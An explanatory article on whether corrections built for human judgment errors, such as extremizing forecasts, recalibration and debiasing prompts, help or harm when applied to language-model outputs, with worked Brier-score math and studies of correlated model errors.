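# When corrections designed for human judgment errors misfire on AI outputs

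## How corrections for human judgment work, and what they assume

People who rely on human judgment usually correct for the errors people commonly make. Forecasting teams adjust the probabilities their members give, psychologists word questions to prevent known biases, interrogators listen for signs of lying, and examiners infer from a few answers how much a candidate knows. These corrections can change the judgment itself, how someone asks for it, or how someone interprets it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now supply many judgments that only people used to supply, and their users have applied the same corrections to them. Some of these corrections still work, but others make the output worse because the model doesn't make the errors they were designed to cancel.

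Averaged forecasts from human crowds are usually too timid, and pushing them away from 50% brings them closer to the truth. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, described a forecasting system made of language models that applies this correction as its last step, turning a 70% forecast into 81%. They used it because their models hedged, often giving something like 60% where 85% was warranted, or 95% for an outcome that was already certain. The correction improved the system's scores. A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried a similar correction on forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the error score rose by 1.7%. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the model and cannot be inferred from how human crowds behave.

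Extremizing a probability p means multiplying its log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), by a factor above 1. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 70% has log odds of about 0.85. Alur and colleagues used a factor of √3, about 1.73, to correct a model's overly cautious probabilities. Multiplying 0.85 by this factor gives 1.47, which converts back to 81%. They took the factor from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), which studies how far to move the average estimate of many experts who know different things away from the prior expectation when nobody knows exactly how their information overlaps.

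### Bias, noise and calibration

Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a scale always reads two kilos too heavy. Noise is scatter, such as a judge giving different answers to the same question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to language models by putting each question to one fixed model at least 30 times in most of its tests. Error that persists across the samples is bias, and the rest is noise. Averaging many answers reduces noise but does not change bias.

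A judge can also make the same error each time it answers a question, too high on one question and too low on another, without leaning in one direction overall. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, therefore separated a model's overall lean from the error that all its answers to a question share. For human forecasters, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, added information as a third factor alongside bias and noise, since a forecaster may be consistent and unbiased but know little.

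A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score, the usual measure of overall accuracy, is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven happen. The squared difference is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for each of the seven and 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the other three, so the score is 0.21. Raising all ten forecasts to 81% would worsen the score to 0.222. If eight of the events had happened, the same change would have improved the score from 0.17 to 0.16.

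In this example, one event in ten is enough to turn a good correction into a bad one. A corrector needs to know the judge's error profile, which consists of the direction and scatter of the errors, the items they affect, the other judges who share them, and any visible signs that accompany them.

### Five corrections and what each takes for granted

**Extremizing** moves an averaged probability forecast closer to 0 or 1, to correct for averages that are too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two causes for this error. First, probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so a person who believes 95% has far more room to err downwards than upwards, and random error pulls the average towards 50%. Second, each forecaster stays closer to 50% to allow for evidence they have not seen. This is sensible for one person,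 but the group as a whole has seen more evidence than any member, so its forecast should not stay as close to 50%.

Extremizing moves a group's forecast closer to 0% or 100%, and it assumes that the judges hold different evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) retells the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of a president whose advisers each put the chance of success at 70%. If they reached that figure from different sources, the president can be far more confident than any of them. If they all read the same file, he effectively has only one opinion. Large extremizing adjustments improved accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency; a diverse group's 30% might become 15% or 10%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, showed that the right amount of extremizing depends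 on how much the judges' information overlaps.

**Recalibration** corrects misuse of the probability scale. People tend to overrate unlikely events and underrate nearly certain ones, and averaging does not remove this error because it is systematic. An analyst compares past forecasts with outcomes, fits a function that maps the stated probabilities to the observed frequencies, and applies it to new forecasts. Platt scaling, a common method, multiplies the log odds by a slope and adds an offset. With a slope above 1 and no offset, it changes a single forecast in the same way as extremizing. Recalibration assumes that the error is stable, so that a stated 70% means the same thing next month, on another subject, as it did in the cases used to fit the function. This assumption is safer for people, whose habits change slowly in this respect, than for a model, which its developer can replace overnight.

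**Debiasing prompts** descend from instructions that psychologists gave to people. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) started from the idea that people misjudge because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people take in new evidence on social issues and another on how people test an impression of someone's personality. In both, getting subjects to consider the opposite corrected more bias than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A user who adds such an instruction to a prompt assumes that the model can produce the counter-arguments and only needs to be asked, and that the instruction will change how the model reaches its verdict, not only the wording around it.

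**Deception cues** rest on the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* sets out one account, in which an honest speaker retrieves a memory, while a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent with itself and with what the listener knows, and watch the listener for suspicion. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* explains the resulting prediction that truthful accounts contain more detail. The cues are unreliable even for people. *Cues to deception* (2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many of the behaviours had little or no connection with lying. The cues all assume that the speaker remembers what happened and that inventing a story takes noticeable effort. Both assumptions may fail for a system that composes true and false sentences by the same procedure.

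**Grading heuristics** are rules of thumb that teachers use to judge a student's work from part of it. A student who solves a hard problem can presumably solve an easy one, and an error in one calculus answer is a reason to check the others closely. Teachers also treat a fluent, orderly answer as some evidence of understanding. These rules save a lot of work as long as harder problems produce more mistakes, mistakes cluster by topic, and people who write well about a subject tend to know it.

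### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same question can produce different answers, each called a draw. An early difference in wording can change the rest of the answer. Draws differ even more when the model searches for evidence. Alur and colleagues found that single forecasts were unstable because some runs missed a key piece of information or settled on the wrong base rate.

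A model's repeated answers to the same question can also be used to measure its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model many times, grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one, and used the share of the most common answer as the measure. For models that had only been pretrained to predict text, this share closely matched accuracy when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The researchers propose that miscalibration leaves room for better predictions, and that training tends to produce improvements that are easy to learn. For example, if a model gave 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions.

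Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's confidence a poorer match for its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 13 points. The models also gave more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the identical answer presented as the user's. The way developers score models may be part of the reason. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

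Yet Alur and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the opposite fault, hedging, which their adjustment from 70% to 81% was meant to correct. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns questions with known answers and the other concerns future events. But no single direction of correction works for both, because moving probabilities away from 50% would reduce the hedging and worsen the overconfidence.

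### Alien mistakes or inherited ones

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, makes the broadest case for expecting human safeguards to fail on AI. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long make mistakes, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. These routines suit human mistakes, which cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, increase with fatigue or distraction, and often come with admitted ignorance. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong, for example, may well answer "I don't know" to the next. Schneier and Sanders argued that models make mistakes at seemingly random times and evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and that models express as much confidence in wrong answers as in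 right ones.

If that is right, the five corrections are considerably weakened. A marker could no longer infer from one good answer that the neighbouring ones are sound. Recalibration would have almost no useful information, because if stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, no function of it can tell them apart. At best, it could replace every confidence figure with the model's average accuracy. Schneier and Sanders still saw some use in human methods. They thought that making a model double-check its work helps to an extent, though the model may produce a plausible explanation for a ridiculous answer. They also recommended asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, which people would not tolerate. This method depends on the errors changing each time the question is asked.

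The essay gives examples rather than measurements, and it describes the models of early 2025. Researchers can still test its two central claims by checking whether a model's errors cluster by topic and difficulty, and by comparing the confidence stated in its correct and incorrect answers.

There is, however, a good argument that corrections designed for people should also work on models. Models learn from text that people wrote, and much post-training relies on human examples and ratings, so models may acquire any human habits of judgment present in that material. Schneier and Sanders themselves noted that models, like respondents to opinion polls, are sensitive to how a question is phrased, and that they fall back on familiar names much as people fall back on whatever comes to mind first. All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated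 large ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated which stage of training introduces such biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This fits the idea that models inherit these biases from human text, most of which they absorb during pretraining.

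Language models can be biased in the opposite direction from people. On the scale Itzhak and colleagues used, a positive score means a bias in the human direction and a negative score means the reverse. For the certainty effect, which is people's excessive preference for a sure thing, the original instruction-tuned version of T5 scored 0.17 and that of OLMo scored −0.13. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, they scored 0.50 and −0.32. An instruction that pushed both models away from the human error would move T5 closer to neutral but OLMo further from it.

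Extremizing would be harder to justify for AI forecasts even if models inherited human biases. Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% is justified largely by what each person knows from their own history that the others don't. Samples from one model all share the same training, so only what they find in separate searches can add evidence that the others lack.

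## Theory: when a correction helps and when it does harm

For the Brier score, a few lines of algebra give the exact point at which a correction stops helping and starts doing harm. Suppose events of a certain kind happen with frequency q, and a forecaster gives each of them probability p. An event that happens scores (1 − p)² and one that doesn't scores p², so the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Multiplying this out and regrouping gives

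q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the events themselves, so even a forecaster who knew q could not avoid it. The term (p − q)² is the excess loss from forecasting p when the frequency is q. A correction only replaces p with another number, f(p), so it does harm whenever f(p) is further from q than p is.

### When 70% should become 81%

Extremizing a forecast of 70% by a factor of 1.73 gives 81.3%. The midpoint is 75.6%, so the correction helps only if events that get a 70% forecast happen more than about 75.6% of the time. If they happen 74% of the time, the forecaster is underconfident, but the correction still makes the score worse because it replaces an error of 4 percentage points with one of 7.3.

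| True frequency | Excess loss at 70% | Excess loss at 81.3% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0452 | +0.0352 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.0127 | +0.0127 |
| 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | −0.0098 |

The correction worsens the score of a forecaster who was ten points too high by more than three times as much as it improves the score of one who was ten points too low. For a single event, moving from 70% to 81.3% improves the score by 0.055 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.170 if it doesn't. To break even, such events must therefore happen about 3.1 times for every time they don't, which is again a frequency of 75.6%. The break-even frequency is 63.4% for a forecast of 60%, and 93.9% for a forecast of 90%.

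Alur and colleagues wrote that corrections of this sort help only when the initial forecast is on the right side of 50%. That is true for a single event, since raising a 70% forecast always improves the score if the event happens. Over many events, being on the right side of 50% is not enough. If a forecaster's 70% events happen 72% of the time, the correction worsens the overall score.

The events behind a 70% forecast need not all have the same chance of happening. The change in the expected score equals (f(p) − p)(f(p) + p − 2q), which is linear in q, so only the average frequency matters. If half the events have a 60% chance and half have an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 70% for all of them is too high on the first half and too low on the second, but still perfectly calibrated. Extremizing these forecasts worsens the expected score by 0.0127 per question. No function of the stated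 probability can do better than leaving it at 70%, because it would have to change the forecast for both kinds of event in the same way.

### Why the average of a human crowd is too timid

Random error near the ends of the probability scale pulls the average too far towards 50% when people average the probabilities themselves, as they usually do. Suppose three forecasters would all say 95% without error, but one errs downwards and another upwards by the same amount in log odds, so they say 72%, 95% and 99.3%. The errors cancel in log odds but not in probabilities, because the low forecast fell 23 points while the high one, limited by the ceiling of 100%, rose only about 4. The mean probability is therefore 89%. The median is still 95%, and so is the mean of the log odds once converted back. Baron and colleagues noted that this distortion leaves the median untouched and, arguably, the mean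 of the log odds too. An analyst who suspects it can change the method of averaging instead of extremizing.

The other cause that Baron and colleagues identified is that each forecaster allows for evidence they haven't seen. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds alike. Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate it with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Someone who sees one flip land heads should estimate that chance at 2/3. If two people each see a different flip land heads, both estimate 2/3 and their average is also 2/3, but anyone who knew about both flips would estimate 3/4.

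The right probability can be far from the average forecast when many people hold independent evidence. Suppose ten people start from even odds, each sees evidence that is independent of the others' given the outcome, and each says 60%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so all ten together raise the probability to about 98%. The right extremizing factor is therefore 10, but it would be 1 if all ten had read the same report.

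Most crowds fall somewhere in between, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) works out how to combine their forecasts. It distinguishes prior information, which everybody has, from private information, which only one expert has, and shared information, which all the experts have but the person combining their forecasts does not. Private information favours extremizing because each forecast gives some weight to the prior, and averaging repeats that weight when the prior should count only once. Shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can favour making the average less extreme instead.

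In the coin example, the right correction can reverse when the two people share evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob watch one flip together, which lands heads, and each watches another alone, which lands heads for Ann and tails for Bob. Ann has seen two heads and says 3/4. Bob has seen one of each and says 1/2, so the average is 0.625. But together they have seen two heads and one tail, which supports an estimate of 0.6. The average counts the shared head twice, so the right correction moves it back towards the starting point of 1/2. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing. They had statistical models in mind as well as people, since models often pick up similar features from their training data. In one of their mathematical examples, anti-extremizing was sometimes right even when the experts shared nothing beyond the prior.

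### How far to extremize when nobody knows the overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a rule that does as well as possible in the worst case. It uses the prior, meaning the estimate that everyone would give before seeing any evidence:

combined estimate = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

With d = 1 the average stays where it is. In the coin example with two separate flips, d = 1.5 turns 2/3 into 3/4. For n forecasters, Neyman and Roughgarden derived the factor

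d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This comes to 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of forecasters grows. For a single forecaster the formula gives exactly 1, which means no extremizing.

The derivation applies to estimates of a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, not to probabilities of an event. It assumes that each expert reports the correct average given their own evidence, that the analyst knows the prior, and that squared error is the right penalty. It also needs a condition called projective substitutes. Roughly, this means that new evidence is worth less to people who already have more evidence. The exact condition is that when any group of experts predicts another group's estimate, telling both groups what one further expert knows never increases the expected squared error of the prediction.

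Some simple cases break this condition. Suppose two people each see one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and must forecast whether their bits differ. Each can only forecast 50%. The two bits together determine the answer, but no method of combining the two 50% forecasts can recover it.

Where the condition holds, extremizing gives a better guarantee than averaging. Neyman and Roughgarden measured how much each method improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement possible with all the evidence. For two experts, averaging guarantees 71% of that improvement and extremizing guarantees 76%, which no other method can beat. For seven experts, the guarantees are 25% and 31%. These guarantees are for the worst case, so the extremizing factor protects against not knowing how much the experts' evidence overlaps and is not an estimate of how underconfident a particular crowd is.

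The rule moves the average away from the prior, which need not be 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If forecasters there average 30% for tomorrow, their evidence points towards rain, and the rule with a factor of 1.73 raises the forecast to about 45%. An analyst who took 50% as the prior would apply the same rule and lower the forecast to about 15%.

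Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested both versions on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. He applied Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to log odds, which goes beyond what they proved. The plain mean of the log odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing away from 50% improved the score to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of these questions that had resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, although Sevilla found it fairly stable over time. Neyman, who saw a draft, warned that the meaning of a prior is unclear when people combine forecasts of separate events, and that the factor should ultimately come from data.

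### Many draws from one model

Now suppose the ten forecasts are draws from one language model, given the same question and documents each time. The distortion near the ends of the scale may remain, because the draws vary and their mean probability moves toward the middle, as a crowd's does. The median avoids most of this distortion. In Alur and colleagues' system, the median of ten forecasts scored almost the same as the mean (0.1138 against 0.1140), which suggests the distortion was small there.

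Ten draws on the same documents contain only one set of evidence, so the argument from private information no longer applies. Neyman and Roughgarden analysed this extreme, in which every expert receives the same signal, and the opposite one, in which all the signals are independent. With ten experts and independent signals, a correction factor of √3 raises the achieved share of the possible improvement from 19% to 32%. When the signals are identical, the plain average already achieves all of the improvement, the same factor cuts the share to 46%, and a factor of 2 would leave the combined estimate no better than the prior.

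In practice, draws differ somewhat in the information they use. Separate searches may find different articles, and even with the same documents, one draw may consider something that another skips. These differences act somewhat like private information and justify a little extremizing. The right amount depends on how similar the draws' errors are, because ten draws with largely the same errors provide much less information than ten independent forecasts.

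A model's forecasts may still be too close to 50% because of hedging. If a model gives 60% on every draw when the evidence warrants 85%, the average of a hundred draws is also 60%. Stretching the forecast can correct this, but the right amount doesn't depend on the number of forecasters or how much their evidence overlaps. Moving from 60% to 85% requires multiplying the log-odds by about 4.3, while a factor of √3 only reaches 67%.

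Alur and colleagues thus got a good result from a theorem that doesn't explain it. The theorem is about many experts with partly separate evidence, and it doesn't involve hedging. In the finished system, they applied the factor of √3 to a single forecast, which a supervising model had produced by reconciling separate attempts. For a single forecaster, Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives a factor of 1, which would leave the forecast unchanged. Choosing the constant beforehand was sensible because it kept them from overfitting it to a benchmark. But √3 worked well here because the models happened to hedge enough to benefit from it.

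The explanation for the factor matters when the model changes. If private information justified the factor, it would depend on how many forecasters there are and how much their sources overlap, so a new model reading the same sources could keep the old factor. If hedging justifies it, users have to measure it again for each model, because the next round of post-training may remove the hedging or turn it into overconfidence. Someone who believed the private-information account would see no reason to recheck after an upgrade and could end up making the forecasts worse, as Yuan and colleagues found a similar correction did for GPT-5.1.

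Checking the calibration of single draws is a rough way to tell the explanations apart. If the model hedges, even its individual forecasts need to be made more extreme. If single draws are well calibrated and only their average is not extreme enough, averaging is the cause, and the analyst should look at the scatter among draws and at differences in the information the model found on each one.

### Slope and offset

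You can't infer the cause of a fitted factor from its size, because extremizing a crowd and recalibrating one forecaster use the same formula. Log-odds extremizing multiplies the mean of the forecasters' log odds by d. That mean is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds. Platt scaling with a slope of d and no offset also multiplies log odds by d, so applying it to the probability that corresponds to this geometric mean gives exactly the extremized forecast.

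Forecasts of 60% and 90%, for example, have odds of 1.5 and 9. The geometric mean of these odds, the square root of their product, is 3.67, which corresponds to a probability of 78.6%. Raising 3.67 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 9.5, or 90.5%. Platt scaling with a slope of 1.73 and no offset also turns 78.6% into 90.5%. Alur and colleagues, who derived this equivalence, describe the starting point as the geometric mean of the forecasts, but their algebra uses the geometric mean of the odds. The distinction matters because geometric means of complementary forecasts don't always add up to 100%. The geometric mean of 60% and 90% is 73.5%, and that of 40% and 10% is 20%.

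People who extremize forecasts usually leave the offset at zero, which makes the correction symmetric around 50%. A forecast of 50% stays the same, and 30% is treated as the mirror image of 70%. Extremizing away from a prior other than 50% requires a nonzero offset. On the log-odds scale that Sevilla used, extremizing away from a prior of 36% by a factor of √3 is equivalent to Platt scaling with a slope of 1.73 and an offset of about 0.42. A forecast of 50% then becomes 60%, because it was above the prior.

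An offset also corrects a forecaster who leans towards "yes", which symmetric stretching cannot do. Suppose a model doubles the true odds of every event it is asked about. An event with a true chance of 50% gets a forecast of 66.7%, and stretching by √3 raises this to 76.9%, further from the truth. Stretching also worsens the forecast for an event with a true chance of 80%, moving it from 88.9% to 97.3%. It helps when the true chance is 20%, lowering the forecast from 33.3% to 23.1%. Halving the odds, which means adding an offset of −0.69 to the log-odds, would correct all three forecasts exactly.

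This example shows how testing a correction on a lopsided set of questions can mislead an analyst. If most of the events are unlikely, as they often are when people ask whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, symmetric stretching improves this model's average score, and the analyst might conclude that the model hedges. The same correction would do harm on a new set in which more of the events are likely, even though the model had not changed.

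Asking each question in both directions reveals a lean towards "yes". The model that doubles the odds gives 66.7% to an event with an even chance and also to the event not happening, so its two answers add up to 133%. A model that only hedges gives answers that add up to 100%. Averaging the log odds of the direct answer with the log odds that the reversed answer implies for the same event cancels the lean and leaves the hedging, which the slope can then correct.

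### How the Metaculus crowd changed

Metaculus was an early case of a correction losing its purpose as the judges improved. By the site's own measure, its volunteers' forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident from then until autumn 2021. In an online debate that autumn, people who had studied the site's record disagreed about whether it still made sense to extremize the forecasts, which means pushing them closer to 0% or 100%.

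On 847 resolved questions, strong extremizing, by a factor of 2.5, barely changed the Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident misses much more heavily than the Brier score. A milder factor of 1.5 then did better than the plain average, and a supporter of extremizing said that this had restored his faith in it.

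A critic replied that the success proved very little. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve them in hindsight, and the gain here could have come from years in which the crowd was much too timid. The harm condition supports this worry. A factor of 1.5 turns a 70% forecast into 78%, which helps only if such events happen more than about 74% of the time. That may well be true for a crowd that is 22% underconfident, but probably not for one that is nearly calibrated. The critic added that Metaculus forecasters can see one another's predictions, which makes their information less independent and weakens the other argument for extremizing.

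The supporter answered that a community's confidence should change gradually, so an analyst could find the extremizing factor that would have worked best on the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next 100. He thought this had about a 70% chance of beating the plain average. When the critic tried the method on roughly the last 200 questions, extremizing beat the plain average by a very small margin.

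Sevilla later argued that Neyman and Roughgarden's formula answers the objection about hindsight because it sets the factor without using any outcomes. That does remove the temptation to pick a flattering factor, but a factor from theory can be just as wrong for a calibrated crowd as one from old data. The improvement Sevilla reported, from 0.116 to 0.111, is an average over questions from different periods, so it doesn't show whether the correction still helped after the crowd became better calibrated.

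The critic's trial was the more relevant test, and it suggests that a correction fitted on recent questions does little damage when calibration changes slowly. Metaculus took years to lose most of its underconfidence, so the last 100 questions were a reasonable guide to the next 100. Questions about the future may take months to resolve, however, and by then the language model whose forecasts were used to fit the correction may no longer be in use.

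## Repeated-sampling experiments: how far models share the same errors

Researchers can measure how far a model's draws share the same errors by putting the same questions to it many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič did this and split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = overall lean + shared error on the question + remainder

The overall lean is the model's mean error across all questions. The shared error is the model's mean error on one question minus the overall lean, so it is present in every draw on that question. The rest of a draw's error changes from draw to draw. If A is the variance of the shared error across questions and B is the average variance of the rest, then r = A/(A + B) is the proportion of the error variance that draws on the same question share. It is also the correlation, across questions, between the errors of two draws on the same question.

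Leaving the overall lean aside, the average of N draws is only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

draws with unrelated errors. If r is 0, thirty draws count as thirty, and if r is 1, they count as one. With r = 0.906, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.906 = 27.3, so thirty draws are worth about 1.1. Drawing more answers hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.1.

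### Thirty estimates worth about one

The figure of 0.906 is the median for the 15 open-weight models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested. The models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants in a conference drank. Because the true values ranged from tiny fractions to astronomical numbers, the researchers measured errors in powers of ten. Depending on the model, a single answer was wrong by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions.

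Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced error by a median of 1.7%, and by at most 5.4%, compared with a single answer. For comparison, the researchers kept the size of each answer's error but randomly made it too high or too low. Averaging thirty of these altered answers would have reduced error by 74% to 79%. The real answers did not influence one another. After the researchers subtracted the error common to each question and run, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between answers in the same group. Averaging helped little because each model made much the same error on a given question every time.

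Two smaller sets of questions gave similar results, with one exception. On 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, the median r was 0.887 and teams of thirty reduced the error by 1.0%. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, one model, gpt-oss-20b, had an r of only 0.19, and averaging thirty of its answers reduced its error by 21.7%. Averaging can therefore work well on a language model when its answers vary enough.

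Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 11 of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion. They also switched off the "thinking" modes in which a model reasons at length before answering. Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions and programming tasks, and found that the varying part of the error grew with the length of the reasoning. Even on the same question, a model's longer answers were less consistent than its shorter ones, though about as accurate. The value of r is therefore probably lower for models that reason at length, so averaging should help them more than it helped the models in the Fermi study.

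### What debate and recalibration changed

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models debate. In two further rounds, each member of a team saw the others' answers and could revise its own. In teams of five, disagreement fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five members gave the same final number on at least half the questions. The shared error stayed the same. Averaging and debate together improved on a single answer by only 2.1%, and required generating fifteen answers instead of one. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Because of a software fault, some teams saw a misread number, but excluding those teams changed the results little. Someone who saw only the final round might take the close agreement among the five answers as confirmation, although the answers were hardly more accurate than before.

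All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion. The trend fitted to Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, predicts an estimate of about 250 million for a true value of ten billion. This pull towards the middle explains a median of 17% of the variance in the shared error.

An analyst could try to correct the compression by stretching the estimates away from a million, much as extremizing stretches probabilities away from 50%. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested a more general correction. They fitted a straight line from the logarithm of the estimate to the logarithm of the true value on nine tenths of the questions, then applied it to the rest. This recalibration put the median error of teams of thirty 4.3% below that of a single answer, compared with 1.5% without it. The improvement came from removing the overall bias, while the variance of the shared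 error changed by only 0.5%.

The fitted line had a slope below 1, so it moved the estimates closer together instead of stretching them. This can happen when mistakes are large enough that the best guess is less extreme than the estimate. An estimate of a trillion may be high because the true value is high or because the model made a large mistake, and a correction that depends only on the estimate adjusts both cases the same way. Although the compression is real, stretching these estimates to undo it would have made them worse.

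### Different models, same wrong answers

Using several models helps more than repeating one, but less than their number suggests. In the Fermi study, the errors of single draws from different models had a correlation of 0.59 across questions, so thirty such draws provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams made of each model alone, but the mixture was no better than a team made only of its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored 4,928 mixtures, and none clearly beat a team made of the most accurate model.

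*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, which covered 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

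Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models. On Helm, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher. The association remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and, where they had the data, for shared architecture and size. They suggest that models may be converging, and cite research showing that different models represent text internally in similar ways. Selection could also contribute, because accurate models answer the easy questions correctly, so the questions that two of them miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

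This overlap makes models less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, weaker models got too much credit, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

Shared errors also make majority voting less accurate. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

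Only four of the 15 models beat the majority vote, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models. The average model scored about 0.75, nearly ten points below the vote. If the models had made their errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Most of that potential gain was lost because the models failed on the same questions.

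### How human crowds compare

People also repeat their own errors. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, asked 471 students eight questions about world statistics, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. The mean squared error was 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average of the two. These figures imply that the two guesses shared about 80% of their squared error. For another group, who guessed again three weeks later, the share was about 69%. Telling students to give a different second answer may have lowered both percentages.

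In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain's competitions, in which people estimated the number of objects in a large container. They calculated that, without any learning, the average of an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of guesses from 1.5 people. This is close to the limit of 1.1 for repeated draws from a model, but the two measures differ because the casino study compared many people on one container, whereas the model study compared errors over many questions. The casino crowd also shared an error, since the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses in 2015 was 86% too high.

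Repeated guessing may help people less as they learn more about a task. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, they were much more accurate, and their answers varied so little that averaging them no longer helped. So consistent answers alone do not distinguish models from people.

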